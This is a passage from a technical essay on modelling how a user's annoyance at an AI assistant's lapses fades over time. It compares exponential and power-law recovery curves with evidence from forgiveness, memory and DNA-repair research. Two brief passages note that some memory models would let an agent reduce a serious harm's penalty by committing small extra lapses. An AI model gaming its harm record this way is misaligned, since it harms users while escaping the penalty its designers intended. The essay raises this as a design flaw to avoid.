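A second proof uses only the tail of the curve, so it also covers curves that follow a power law at high ages but are irregular at low ones.

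If k(u) is a finite sum of exponentials, possibly multiplied by polynomials, and tends to zero, then each exponential is multiplied at every step by a factor of size below 1. These factors may be complex numbers, which produce oscillations. To prove the claim, suppose some factor has size 1 or more, and divide k(u) by the size of its fastest-growing part. This leaves a sum of steady oscillations (or constants) with different frequencies, plus a remainder that tends to zero. Over a long period, the average squared size of this sum, without the remainder, equals the sum of the squared sizes of its coefficients, which is positive. The oscillations therefore cannot cancel each other forever, so k(u) cannot tend to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

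Polynomials grow more slowly than any exponential, so k(u) must eventually stay below C r^u for some constant C and some r less than 1. A power law eventually exceeds any such bound, because the fraction it keeps from one step to the next, ((1+u)/(2+u))^α, rises towards 1 and in time passes any r. Even the slow exponential 0.99^u, which is larger than 1/(1+u) from age 1 to age 643, is smaller from age 644 on.

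### Permanent harm, delayed peaks and fixed windows

The theorem sorts other patterns of harm too, and the results do not follow the length of the memory.

| Recovery curve | Pattern | Variables needed |
|---|---|---|
| λ^u | steady healing | 1 |
| 1 at every age | permanent harm | 1 |
| 0.25 + 0.75λ^u | partial healing | 2 |
| (1+u)λ^u | delayed peak | 2 |
| λ^u (1 + cos ωu)/2 | a grievance that returns in waves | 3 |
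| 1 up to age W − 1, then 0 | a fixed window of W steps | W |
| (1+u)^(−α) | power law | no finite number |

Permanent harm is exponential fading with λ = 1, and its one variable is the running total behind a spent safety budget.

A process with a hidden part can produce partial healing. Stephan and Stephan (2018), in *Memory equations as reduced Markov processes*, describe particles that change from one type to another at rate a and change back at rate b. An observer who sees only one type finds that its behaviour depends on its past, though the full system has no such dependence. If the two types represent open and dormant grievances, with open ones going dormant at rate a, the share of the original grievance still open after time t is b/(a+b) + (a/(a+b))e^(−(a+b)t). When a is three times b, this share falls towards a quarter, not zero. Stephan and Stephan warn that more than one hidden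 process can produce the same memory, so fitting a user's annoyance with two variables does not show that the user has two kinds of annoyance.

Some harms get worse before they get better, like a rude remark that colleagues repeat to each other. With λ = 0.8, the curve (1+u)λ^u rises from 1 to about 2.05 at ages 3 and 4 and then fades. Because it exceeds 1, k is no longer strictly a fraction. The agent can follow this curve with two totals. It updates the first as usual, F_t = λF_(t−1) + x_t, and feeds it into the second, H_t = λH_(t−1) + F_t. Adding more totals to the chain makes the peak come later. Wernecke and colleagues note that modellers in biology often choose delay curves of this family because they are easy to analyse.

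Harm that never heals needs only one variable, but a fixed window, in which an offence counts in full for an hour and then not at all, can need thousands. The agent has to know when each offence will expire, so it must keep the entire record of the past hour. That takes 60 variables if a step lasts a minute and 3,600 if it lasts a second. In continuous time no finite number is enough, for the same reason that the state of a system with a fixed delay is its whole trajectory over the delay. If each step contains at most one offence, the record of a W-step window is a string of W bits, which the finite labels of Bacchus and colleagues can handle, though there are 2^W of them.

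### When harm feeds back into the system

The table test concerns a record that only receives harm. An agent also faces feedback, since a user's past annoyance changes how she behaves, and her behaviour changes what the agent does next. Federico and Tankov (2013), in *Finite-dimensional representations for controlled diffusions with delay*, study a problem of this kind, where an agent controls a quantity that moves randomly in continuous time. The quantity's drift and volatility may both depend on weighted averages of its own past.

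How a weighted average changes over time depends on the derivative of its weighting curve. If that derivative is a combination of curves the agent already tracks, the agent needs no new variable. The derivative of an exponential is a multiple of itself, so one variable is enough. The derivative of u e^(−u/τ) combines e^(−u/τ) with the original curve, so two variables are enough. The derivative of 1/(1+u) is −1/(1+u)², the next is 2/(1+u)³, and each further derivative is a curve that no combination of the earlier ones can produce, so no fixed number of variables is enough. Federico and Tankov prove that the derivatives of a finite set of curves are all combinations of curves in that set only if the set consists of exponentials, possibly multiplied by polynomials, sines and cosines. When all the weights in the problem come from such a set of n curves, n + 1 variables describe the controlled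 system exactly. When they don't, Federico and Tankov multiply a single exponential by polynomials of increasing degree, which gives an approximation with as many variables as the designer chooses.

This condition is only sufficient, so a controlled system that fails it may still need only finitely many variables. In *Finite Dimensional State Representation of Linear and Nonlinear Delay Systems* (2017), Diekmann, Gyllenberg and Metz give necessary and sufficient conditions for linear systems with an outside input, which include remembered harm, but only sufficient conditions for nonlinear systems. In *On models of physiologically structured populations* (2019), they ask the same question about populations whose members differ in age or size, namely when a few ordinary differential equations capture everything relevant. A record of harms is such a population, in which each harm event is a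 member that is born, ages and counts for less over time.

The theorem gives how much memory an agent needs to reproduce H. It applies in full only when the agent needs H at every step because of the charge, the limit or the user's behaviour. It does not apply in full when each harm can be charged up front.

### Could one number hold the whole history?

One objection to counting variables at all is that a real number has infinitely many digits, so one variable can store any history. If each step contains either one lapse or none, the agent can write its record as a decimal with the newest step first, so that 0.1001 means a lapse now and another three steps ago. To update the record z with a new digit x, the agent computes (z + x)/10, which moves every old digit one place to the right and puts x in front. Remembered harm under any curve, including 1/(1+u), is then a function of z.

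The objection is correct, and it doesn't need a special code, since the update is exponential fading with λ = 0.1. Annoyance under 0.5^u also works as a code because every history gives a different total, as the count of 1,024 values after ten steps implies. The theorem still holds because it requires H to be a weighted sum of the stored numbers, and the function that reads the digits of z is not a weighted sum.

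In practice, a standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant binary digits, so a binary version of the code loses every lapse older than the latest 53 steps. If an assistant has lapsed at each of 1,000 steps, remembered harm under 1/(1+u) is 7.49. The latest 53 lapses contribute 4.56 of this, and the code loses the other 39%. A planner that divides the decimal version into 100 cells loses even more, because each cell records only what happened in the last two steps. It would be fairer to compare such codes with ordinary totals by counting bits instead of variables.

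Learning from the code would be hard even with unlimited digits, because learning algorithms generalize by treating similar inputs alike, and almost identical codes can require quite different behaviour. Two histories that agree on the last 30 steps have decimal codes less than 10^−30 apart, yet after 1,000 steps their remembered harm can differ by 3.49.

If harms can be of any size, a stronger argument rules out every summary that changes continuously with the harms, linear or not. Suppose n numbers summarize the past, and consider histories made of n + 1 consecutive harms. The Hilbert matrix of size n + 1 has a non-zero determinant, so any two different histories of this kind produce different values of H, either immediately or within the next n steps. An exact summary must therefore give each history a different set of n numbers. But L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain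 implies that no continuous map from n + 1 dimensions to n can keep all points distinct. Codes that interleave the digits of several harms avoid this only by being discontinuous, since a tiny change in one harm, from 0.4999 to 0.5000, rewrites digits throughout the record. The argument also assumes that each harm fades according to its own age, which may not hold for a power law if the total heals as a whole.

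## When can a power-law recovery still be tracked with one or two numbers?

Under power-law fading, recovery from each harm slows as that harm ages, so the agent needs a growing memory to keep track of every harm's age. If all harms recover on a shared schedule, their separate ages don't matter, and one or two numbers are enough to track a power law exactly. This happens if harms heal as a single pool, if each new lapse restarts recovery from all earlier ones, or if the speed of healing depends only on the date. The finite-state theorem doesn't cover these cases, but each rests on a different assumption about how harm behaves.

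### Harm that heals as one pool

Let h be the user's total annoyance, and suppose it heals at a rate equal to its own square:

dh/dt = −h².

Then 1/h grows by one for every unit of time, so 1/h(t) = 1/h_0 + t, and

h(t) = h_0 / (1 + h_0 t).

For a single lapse, h_0 is 1 and this becomes 1/(1+t). The agent stores only h, not the dates of past harms. At each step it replaces h with h/(1+h) and adds any new harm. Other power laws work the same way. If dh/dt = −αh^(1+1/α), a harm of 1 fades as (1+t)^(−α). As with exponential fading, adding this one number to the state restores the Bellman equation.

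The drawback is that harms no longer add. At t = 9, a harm of 1 leaves 0.100 and a harm of 2 leaves 0.105. A harm of a million leaves 0.111, because h(t) stays below 1/t however large the initial harm h_0 is. The total annoyance over the first 1,000 units of time is ln(1 + 1000h_0), which is 6.9 for one lapse and 7.6 for two at once. The second lapse therefore adds only a tenth as much penalty as the first for an agent penalized by h at every moment, so an agent that has decided to commit one lapse has little reason to avoid a second.

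A designer who uses this model has to assume that large harms heal proportionally faster than small ones, and that a new harm speeds up recovery from earlier ones. This could be true where more harm brings more effort to repair it. If a company assigns support staff in proportion to the number of open complaints, and each person also works faster when more complaints are open, the backlog shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to its square. The assumptions are much less plausible for interruptions, because a second interruption would have to help the user get over the first.

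### Broken DNA as a real case

Radiation breaks strands of DNA, and cells repair much of this damage. Under first-order repair, each break has the same chance of being repaired in any given minute, so the damage fades exponentially. Under second-order repair, two things must meet before a repair can happen, such as two loose ends from a common pool. With twice as many ends, each finds a partner twice as fast, so the damage h follows dh/dt = −ch², where c sets the speed.

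Jack Fowler, a radiation biologist, raised this possibility for DNA breaks in 1999. Dale, Fowler and Jones (1999) modeled closely spaced radiation doses, assuming that sublethal damage, which a cell can survive and repair, undergoes second-order repair. Closely spaced doses resemble repeated lapses because the next dose can arrive before the tissue has recovered from the last.

Plotting the fraction of damage remaining, f, against time can distinguish first-order from second-order repair. The logarithm of f follows a straight line if repair is first-order, and 1/f does if it is second-order. Fowler (2002), in *Repair between Dose Fractions*, notes that more and more animal experiments had found repair slowing over time, and that researchers usually described this with two exponential components. For DNA strand breaks, however, plots of 1/f against time gave straight lines. A second-order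 curve needs only one rate, while the two-component description needs two rates and a mixing proportion. Not all the data Fowler analysed fell on a line, perhaps because different kinds of break were present in different proportions.

A straight line doesn't show that the damage heals as a pool, though, and Fowler lists a second-order process as one of two suggested causes. In 1998, Foray, Monroco and colleagues proposed that each double-strand break has its own repair half-time. They fitted this model to repair curves from two human cell lines, one deficient in repair. With a suitable spread of repair rates, the exponentials average to exactly 1/(1+t), so the reciprocal plot is straight even though no break affects any other.

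The two explanations can be told apart by changing the dose. The table gives 1/f, where f is the fraction still unrepaired. All the rates are chosen so that half of a unit dose heals in the first unit of time.

| Time | One exponential rate, any dose | Pooled repair, dose 1 | Pooled repair, dose 2 | A spread of rates, any dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
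| 9 | 512 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

At dose 1, pooled repair and a spread of rates give identical columns. At dose 2, the line for pooled repair is twice as steep, while the line for a spread of rates is unchanged. An agent must remember more if there is a spread of rates, because the damage from separate doses then adds up in a way that one number can't track. A designer who sees a user's annoyance fall as 1/(1+t) after one lapse can't yet tell which mechanism is at work, and should check whether the user recovers proportionally faster from a bigger offence before storing a single pooled total.

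### When a new lapse restarts the clock

An agent can also save memory by treating all remaining annoyance as if it came from the latest lapse. It stores two numbers, the annoyance L just after that lapse and the time v since then. The current annoyance is L k(v), where the recovery curve k can have any shape. When a new lapse adds annoyance x, the agent replaces L with L k(v) + x and resets v to zero.

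A restart doesn't change exponential fading, because λ^v λ^w = λ^(v+w). Exponentials are the only continuous recovery curves with this property, apart from a curve that drops to zero at once. Under a power law, a restart moves what remains of an old harm back to the steep early part of the curve, where it fades much faster than it would have if the agent had behaved well.

Suppose the assistant does ten units of harm at step 0, perhaps by deleting a document, and then commits a lapse of 0.01 at each of the next ten steps. If harms add and each fades as 1/(1+u), remembered harm is 0.94 at the end. If each lapse instead restarts the clock for all remembered harm, what remains from the deletion halves at every step and the total is only 0.03. An agent that learns from this record could start committing small offences to reduce the remembered harm from a serious one. Ignoring small lapses when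 resetting the clock would prevent this, but the agent would then have to store them separately.

Using this model means assuming that a new offence absorbs the old ones, so that the user starts getting over all of them afresh. It is at least as plausible that, for people, a new offence brings the old ones back at full strength. Tracking that also takes two numbers, the total harm N ever caused and the time v since the last lapse, with annoyance equal to N k(v). This second model overstates annoyance where the first understates it. After ten lapses and 1,000 quiet steps, one more lapse raises annoyance to 11, whereas harms that add and fade as 1/(1+u) would come to 1.01.

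### How a flashcard scheduler does it

The best-developed clock-reset model with a power law comes from software for learning vocabulary. The flashcard program Anki uses an algorithm called FSRS (Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler) to predict when a user is about to forget a card. Anki's documentation describes each memory with three quantities. Retrievability R is the chance that the user can recall the card now, stability S is the number of days R takes to fall from 100% to 90%, and difficulty D measures how hard it is to increase S.

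The scheduler originally used an exponential forgetting curve. Its creator dates the switch to a power law to July 2023, in *the history of fsrs for anki*, and Expertium, in *A technical explanation of FSRS*, gives the reason as a better fit to the data. In the sixth version, FSRS-6, whose code appears in docs.rs' *fsrs 5.2.0*, the curve at t days after the last review is

R = (1 + F t/S)^(−w), with F = 0.9^(−1/w) − 1.

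The constant F makes R equal 90% at t = S. The exponent w is one of 21 parameters that the software can fit to a user's review history, and its default is about 0.15. With that default, a card with a stability of ten days has a 69% chance of recall after 100 days and 49% after 1,000. An exponential with the same stability would give 35% and 0.003%.

Every review restarts this curve at 100%. The review history affects only how fast the curve falls afterwards, through stability (S) and difficulty (D). The algorithm updates both from their old values, the current R and the user's grade. In one of the code's own tests, recalling a card of difficulty 3 at R = 70% raises its stability from 5 days to 58.7. In another, forgetting an easy card at R = 90% cuts its stability from 5 days to 1.05. The scheduler never goes back to the list of reviews, because it needs only the stored S and D and the number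 of days since the last review, as the instructions in docs.rs' *fsrs 6.6.2* show.

The newest version, FSRS-7, stores more. In August 2026, Corpa (2026) published *haskell-fsrs*, a port of the finished model, which has 34 parameters and keeps three numbers per card: the difficulty, a stability, and a second stability for a trace that decays faster. The forgetting curve is now a mixture of two power laws, one for each trace, and the second trace lets the model distinguish a review minutes later from one weeks later. A developer confirmed in the thread on *Anki 26.05 Beta 1* that the beta still ran FSRS-6.

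The move to two traces suggests that a single stability value left out some information about the past. Even within one version, that value is a rough summary. On one of his decks, Expertium found that an earlier version's predictions of average stability were off by about 33% when he grouped cards by difficulty, and by 12% when he grouped them by previous stability.

FSRS also solves an easier problem than tracking harm. Each successful review resets a card's retrievability to 100%, its maximum, so there is nothing to add up. A designer who copied FSRS for harm would have to assume that annoyance returns to the same maximum after every lapse by the agent, and that earlier lapses only change how long the user takes to get over it. Two lapses at once would then annoy the user no more than one. A lapse repeated just as the user was getting over the last one would also leave the longest grudge,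 because in FSRS a successful review strengthens a memory most when the user had almost forgotten the card. That may well be true of some people, but flashcard data are not evidence for it.

### Measuring time from a fixed start

Harms can keep adding up if their weights depend on the date instead of the age. Graham Cormode and co-authors call this forward decay in their work on data streams, because it measures time forwards from a fixed origin. Number the steps from 1, and let a harm from step s count s/t at step t. Then

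H_t = (1·x_1 + 2·x_2 + … + t·x_t) / t.

The agent keeps the sum in the brackets, adds t·x_t at each step, and divides by the current time t. Equivalently, it multiplies the old H by (t−1)/t and adds the new harm. All old harms shrink by the same fraction at a given step, so the agent doesn't need to remember when each one occurred. The update is linear, like those in the theorem, but its weights change with t, while the theorem requires the same weights at every step.

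At age u, a harm from step s counts s/(s+u), or 1/(1+u/s). This is a power law in the harm's age, but later harms fade more slowly because their age is divided by a larger s. A harm from step 1 fades as 1/(1+u) and halves by step 2, while one from step 100 halves by step 200 and one from step 10,000 by step 20,000. Ten steps after a lapse at step 1,000, 99% of the harm still counts, whereas 1/(1+u) would leave 9%.

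Here the designer has to assume that recovery takes longer in proportion to how long the agent has been running. This may be true of some betrayals of trust, where a user who has relied on an assistant for ten years might take ten more to get half over a serious breach, but it is absurd for an ordinary interruption. The choice of origin also matters, because reinstalling the assistant would reset the origin and make the next lapse fade within a few steps. The designer can't fix the slow fading by occasionally moving the origin forward, because a harm from before the new origin would get a negative weight.

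### One lapse cannot tell the models apart

After a single unit of harm at step 1, all these models give the same curve as ordinary power-law fading. The curves differ only if the agent causes harm again.

| History | Harms add, each fading as 1/(1+u) | One pool | Clock restarts | Fixed origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse at step 1, seen at step 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Lapses at steps 1 and 10, seen at step 19 | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.579 |
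| A lapse at every step up to 1,000, seen at step 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 500.5 |
| The same, then 100 harmless steps | 2.39 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 455 |

The clock-restart column is for the version that adds new harm to what remains of the old. If harms add, this version and the pool both greatly underestimate the user's annoyance after many lapses. After 1,000 lapses and 100 harmless steps, their estimates are less than a hundredth of the true level, while the fixed origin's estimate is about 190 times too high. A designer who has measured recovery only after isolated lapses, all of the same size and early in the agent's operation, has no evidence for choosing between the columns. Measuring recovery after two lapses a few steps apart and a long enough wait would be far more informative.

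## Do real harms fade exponentially or by a power law?

Most research on recovery follows people after a single offence, so it can describe one recovery curve but not how several harms combine. Studies of resentment and memory mostly find that recovery slows more over time than a single exponential allows. Whether it follows a power law is much less certain, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure harm and on whether researchers fit a curve to each person or to a group.

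### Forgiveness after a real offence

Forgiveness studies come closest to the case of the annoyed user. *On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (McCullough, Luna et al., 2010) followed students whom someone had recently hurt, often through infidelity, neglect, insults or a betrayed confidence. In Study 1, 372 students filled in their first questionnaire an average of six days after the offence. Some then answered daily for three weeks, and others answered about every two weeks, five times in all. In Study 2, 125 students answered on up to 21 days, and 62 of them answered again about three months later. The questionnaire measured students' desire for revenge, desire to avoid the offender, and remaining goodwill.

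The researchers converted the answers to a log-odds scale. When a person falls one unit on this scale, their odds of giving the harsher of two neighbouring answers, such as "strongly agree" instead of "agree", fall by a factor of 2.72. The researchers then fitted eight models of change. Each person had a separate starting level and, in models that included change, a separate rate. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. A gap of more than 10 conventionally counts as very strong evidence for the model with the lower BIC. The table gives each model's BIC relative to that of the logarithmic curve.

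| Course of ill will over time | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −82 | −164 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | +25 | +243 |
| Exponential | +259 | +155 |
| Exponential in the square root of time | +268 | +97 |
| Power law | +422 | +105 |
| Hyperbolic | +1,553 | did not converge |
| No change | +1,764 | +694 |

Under the logarithmic curve, the typical student's score in Study 1 fell by 2.03 units in the first 91 days, which cut the odds of a harsher answer by a factor of 7.6. In Study 2 the factor was 6.8. The next fall of the same size would take about 23 years.

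The quadratic curve fits best in both studies, but it eventually turns upwards, which would mean that people grow angrier without limit. McCullough and colleagues rejected it for that reason and attributed its good fit to the frequent early questionnaires, which may have changed how people felt. As evidence, they showed that curvature was greater in people with shorter follow-up, although the difference was only marginally significant in Study 2. A true logarithmic curve would produce the same pattern, because it bends most in the first days. If the questionnaires did create curvature, they also helped the logarithmic curve fit better than the straight line.

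The logarithmic curve also falls without limit, so it can't be right forever. But it falls so slowly that this hardly matters in practice. On this curve, the typical student in Study 1 would need about 2,100 years to reach the lowest score anyone in the study received.

### Exponential on one scale, power law on another

The exponential fits better than the power law by 163 points in Study 1 and worse by 50 points in Study 2. By the usual standard, each gap is very strong evidence against the worse-fitting curve. One weakness of this comparison is that both curves fall towards zero, so their fits depend on the researchers' choice to set zero at the lowest score in the data. A different zero would not affect the fit of the straight line or the logarithmic curve, because each has a free constant that absorbs the shift.

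Those two curves also allow a fairer comparison. Suppose that harm is the odds of a harsher answer, not the logarithm of the odds. If the score falls in a straight line, the odds fall exponentially. If the score is s − 0.449 ln t after t days, as in Study 1, the odds are

e^s · t^(−0.449),

which is a power law. On this scale the power law beats the exponential in both studies, by 25 points and by 243. This is arithmetic on the published fits, and McCullough and colleagues do not make the claim themselves. The students in Study 1 therefore support exponential fading if harm is the score, and power-law fading if harm is the odds. An exponent of 0.45 is also very slow, close to the 1/√(1+u) curve, for which the up-front penalty grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

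The table follows a person whose odds of giving the harsher answer are 3 to 1 on the first day.

| Day | Log-odds score | Odds | Chance of the harsher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100 | −0.97 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 0.13 | 12% |

Each tenfold increase in time lowers the log-odds score by the same amount and the odds by the same fraction, but the chance doesn't fall by a constant amount or a constant fraction. A designer has to decide which column measures the harm. If the harm depends on how likely an annoyed user is to mute the assistant, the right measure is probably something like the chance. The choice also determines what adding harms means, because adding two log-odds scores multiplies the odds.

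### Earlier studies that found a straight line

In *Forgiveness, Forbearance, and Time* (2003), McCullough, Fincham and Tsang had found no sign that recovery slowed over time. They surveyed 73 students weekly for five weeks about offences up to 16 weeks old, and 89 other students about every two weeks, starting within a week of the offence. On a five-point scale, the wish for revenge and the wish to avoid the offender fell by 0.04 to 0.08 points a week. A curve did not fit the data significantly better than a straight line. Goodwill did not rise significantly in either group, so if the harm is lost goodwill, these students showed no clear recovery.

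McCullough and colleagues later gave several reasons for the straight lines. The samples were small, and nobody answered more than five times. The scores were also raw totals, which compress differences between people near the ends of the scale, and the researchers had not tried logarithmic, exponential or power-law curves. The 2003 figures fit this explanation. In the group of 89, the average wish for revenge went from 1.84 to 1.71, 1.65, 1.57 and 1.55, on a scale with a minimum of 1. The decline seems to slow, but the scores are too close to the minimum, and the sample is too small, to tell whether it really does.

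The earlier paper's 89 students are among the 372 people in Study 1 of the later paper. Their records looked linear when analyzed alone, but contributed to a logarithmic curve after the researchers rescaled them and added more people. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence for steady recovery.

### Forgetting

McCullough and colleagues took their candidate curves from research on memory, though they warn that the resemblance between forgiving and forgetting may be a coincidence. There is much more evidence on forgetting, some of which Tribukait and Eiken (2015) review in *On the time course of short-term forgetting*. In 1991, Wixted and Ebbesen found that a power law fitted the data better than five other curves, including the exponential, in three experiments. The tasks ranged from pigeons remembering something for six seconds to people recognizing faces after two weeks. Rubin and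 Wenzel fitted 105 two-parameter curves to 210 published data sets, and the power law was one of four that fitted a wide range of them.

Another of the four was an exponential in the square root of time, e^(−c√t). It eventually falls below every power law but stays above every ordinary exponential, so by the earlier argument about the speed of fading, no fixed number of variables can track it exactly. An agent could face the same memory problem even if the power law is wrong.

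Choosing between two similar curves can also change a study's conclusion. In *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* (2024), people studied material by attending either to its meaning or to its sound. In one experiment, a power law explained 45% of the variation for meaning and 59% for sound, while a logarithmic curve explained 41% and 54%. The two kinds of material faded at clearly different rates under the power law but not under the logarithmic curve.

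The oldest data come from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who around 1880 memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after seven delays, from 20 minutes to 31 days. Murre and Dros fitted several curves to his results, to Ebbinghaus's, and to those of Mack and Seitz, two subjects in an earlier German replication. They compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalizes extra parameters. A lower score is better, and a gap of more than 2 is meaningful.

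| Learner | Power law | Two exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | −28.8 | −21.3 |
| Mack | −18.2 | −23.2 |
| Seitz | −24.5 | −25.0 |
| Dros | −16.6 | −24.5 |
| Average | −22.0 | −23.5 |

The power law fits Ebbinghaus's data clearly better, two exponentials fit Mack's and Dros's clearly better, and the two fit Seitz's about equally well. Dros's result depends heavily on one delay. After 31 days he saved only 4% of the learning time, while the other three saved 20% or more, and this point accounts for about half of the power law's squared error. Dros had learned all his 31-day lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster, and correcting for this raises the 4% to about 14%.

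Memory researchers also face the problem of scale. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings do not depend on how well someone first learned the material, whereas curves based on the chance of recall do. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, explain that recall can mislead because a person recalls an item only if the memory is stronger than some threshold. The curve therefore depends on how many memories are near the threshold as well as on how fast each one fades.

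A designer who counts complaints would have the same difficulty. Suppose that users' annoyance starts on average two points above the level at which they complain, with a standard deviation of one point, and that everyone's annoyance falls by half a point a week. Then 98% of users complain at the start, 84% after two weeks, 50% after four, 16% after six and 2% after eight. Complaints fall slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though every user recovers at a constant speed.

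### When individuals are exponential and the group is not

People recover at very different rates. In Study 1 of the 2010 paper, the standard deviation of the rate of forgiveness was 0.77 units, larger than the average of 0.45, and about 6% of the students became significantly less forgiving over time. Because of such variation, a group's recovery can follow a power law even if no individual's does.

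Suppose a user's annoyance after time t is e^(−rt), where the rate r differs from user to user. Let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with density b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br)/Γ(a). The average annoyance is then

∫ e^(−rt) · b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a) dr

= (b^a / Γ(a)) ∫ r^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)r) dr

= b^a / (b+t)^a

= (1 + t/b)^(−a).

This is exactly a power law. Recovery slows because the users who recover quickly soon have almost no annoyance left, so more and more of what remains belongs to those who recover slowly. The exponent a is larger when users' recovery rates are more alike, since the standard deviation of the rates is their mean divided by √a. An exponent of 1 requires a standard deviation equal to the mean. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the exponent is 100, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential until very little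 annoyance is left.

With a = b = 1, the average is 1/(1+t), so 10% of the annoyance remains at t = 9. Few users are close to that average. The median user has 0.2% left, while the tenth of users who recover most slowly still have 65% on average and account for about two-thirds of the group's total. An assistant that applied the average curve to everyone would be too cautious with most users and not nearly cautious enough with the few who were still annoyed.

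Tribukait and Eiken's own experiment shows how much averaging can matter in real data. They put 27 people in a large centrifuge, which made them feel tilted although their sense of gravity signalled that they were upright. The feeling faded over six minutes, and the subjects recorded it by repeatedly adjusting a glowing line until it seemed horizontal. An exponential fitted better than a power law in 40 of 44 runs, with an average time constant of 85 seconds and a standard deviation of 62 seconds. When the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 settings together, the exponential was only slightly better, with a typical error of 7.20° compared with 7.39° for the power law.

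Tribukait and Eiken say this confirms that averaging exponentials can generate a power law, but that slightly overstates the result. The two curves fitted the pooled data almost equally well, and the exponential still fitted clearly better when they averaged the settings within time intervals. The evidence from learning, which they also review, is stronger. Heathcote and colleagues analysed 475 people acquiring skills and found that an exponential described more than 80% of the individual cases better, while averaging favoured the power law.

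### What the agent needs to know about the user

If each user's annoyance fades exponentially and the agent knows the rate, one variable is enough, however much users differ. If the agent doesn't know the rate and never sees how the user reacts, its expected remembered harm follows the power law, which no fixed number of variables can track exactly. The up-front penalty still works if the charge is proportional to harm, but if the charge is the square of harm, even the exact average curve gives the wrong answer. With a = b = 1, one lapse leaves an average harm of 0.1 after nine steps, and the square of that is 0.01. The average of the squares is 1/(1+18), or 0.053, more than five times as much, because a few very resentful users account for most of it.

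An agent that can observe the user's reactions can do better. After a single lapse, one exact reading of her annoyance H at a later time t gives her rate, r = −ln(H)/t. If the readings are noisy, the agent can keep a list of possible rates, with a running total and a probability for each. Five candidate rates require five totals and four probabilities, since the probabilities sum to 1. As readings accumulate, one rate usually becomes much more probable than the rest, and the agent can drop the others. In this case, the agent needs the extra memory only while it is learning her rate.

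That does not help if the slowing happens within each person. McCullough and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each student, so averaging over students cannot fully explain the slowing they found. Tribukait and Eiken cite Sikström's argument that one person's memory can follow a power law if it rests on several traces that fade at different rates. Similarly, DNA breaks that are repaired at different rates can make repair within one tissue look like a power law. If a harm fades this way, the agent needs a separate total for each rate, however well it knows the user.

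### Carbon dioxide

A sum of exponentials is the usual model for one important physical harm. In 2013, Fortunat Joos and colleagues combined results from many models of the carbon cycle to estimate how much of a sudden release of carbon dioxide is still in the air after t years. They summarized the average as

0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304).

About 68% of an emission remains after ten years, 41% after a hundred and 24% after a thousand. Although the decline slows, four running totals reproduce the formula exactly, one for the constant and one for each exponential. A company that wanted an agent to account for the remaining effect of its past emissions could use these totals.

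The formula is a convenient fit over about a thousand years, and it doesn't show that the underlying process has only four parts. Over much longer periods, reactions with rocks and sediments also remove most of the carbon represented by the constant, so the constant shouldn't be read as permanent harm. The fraction that remains also depends on how much carbon dioxide the air already holds, so the effects of separate releases add only approximately.

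### What these records cannot settle

We can rarely tell a power law from two or three exponentials using a short record, but their predictions can differ greatly at longer delays, as Ebbinghaus's data show. At 31 days, his longest delay, both of the curves Murre and Dros fitted put his savings at about 20%. Extended to one year, the power law gives 15% and the two exponentials give 0.1%. An agent that had to remember harm for a month could use either curve, but these data don't establish which it should use for a year.

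Tribukait and Eiken summarize the criteria that Rubin and colleagues proposed for data that can tell such curves apart. The criteria include at least nine delays, a large ratio between the longest delay and the shortest, and separate fits for each individual. Ebbinghaus used only seven delays, but the longest was about 2,300 times the shortest. In the forgiveness studies, many students answered more than nine times, but on average their answers ran only from day 6 to day 42 in Study 1 and from day 11 to day 82 in Study 2, a ratio of seven or eight.

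The forgiveness studies also don't test whether harms add, because each student reported on one offence. McCullough and colleagues could not control what happened between the student and the offender afterwards, so an apology or a new quarrel may have affected some of the curves. From the logarithmic curve, they predict that if two offences feel equally bad today, the older one should fade more slowly from now on, though they say this still needs testing. A one-variable memory could not reproduce this difference, because it would store the same value for both offences. McCullough and colleagues add that many therapists have told them the opposite, that forgiving gets easier once people have had time to put an offence into perspective. A direct test would ask the same person repeatedly about two offences of different ages.

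With an AI assistant, the effect of time is also hard to separate from the effect of good behaviour. A user who trusts the assistant again a week after an error may do so because a week has passed, or because it has since given her fifty correct answers. A recovery curve fitted to her ratings would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a designer could randomly assign some users to a week's break after the error and compare them with users who kept working with the assistant.

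## How many exponentials does it take to imitate a power law?

If harms add up and each one fades by a power law from the time it occurred, no fixed number of variables can track them exactly, so the designer has to approximate, which can take far fewer variables. Halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, tracking 1/(1+u) exactly takes 500 variables, but a sum of 12 exponentials stays within 1% of the curve for the whole run. Adding five more exponentials maintains that accuracy for a million steps.

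### A power law is a blend of exponentials

It is convenient to write x = 1 + u, which turns 1/(1+u) into 1/x. For every α above 0,

x^(−α) = (1/Γ(α)) ∫ s^(α−1) e^(−sx) ds,

where s runs from 0 to infinity. This is the earlier average over users with different recovery rates, with a = α, b = 1 and x in place of 1 + t. The exponential e^(−sx) carries the weight s^(α−1)/Γ(α), so all rates carry the same weight when α = 1.

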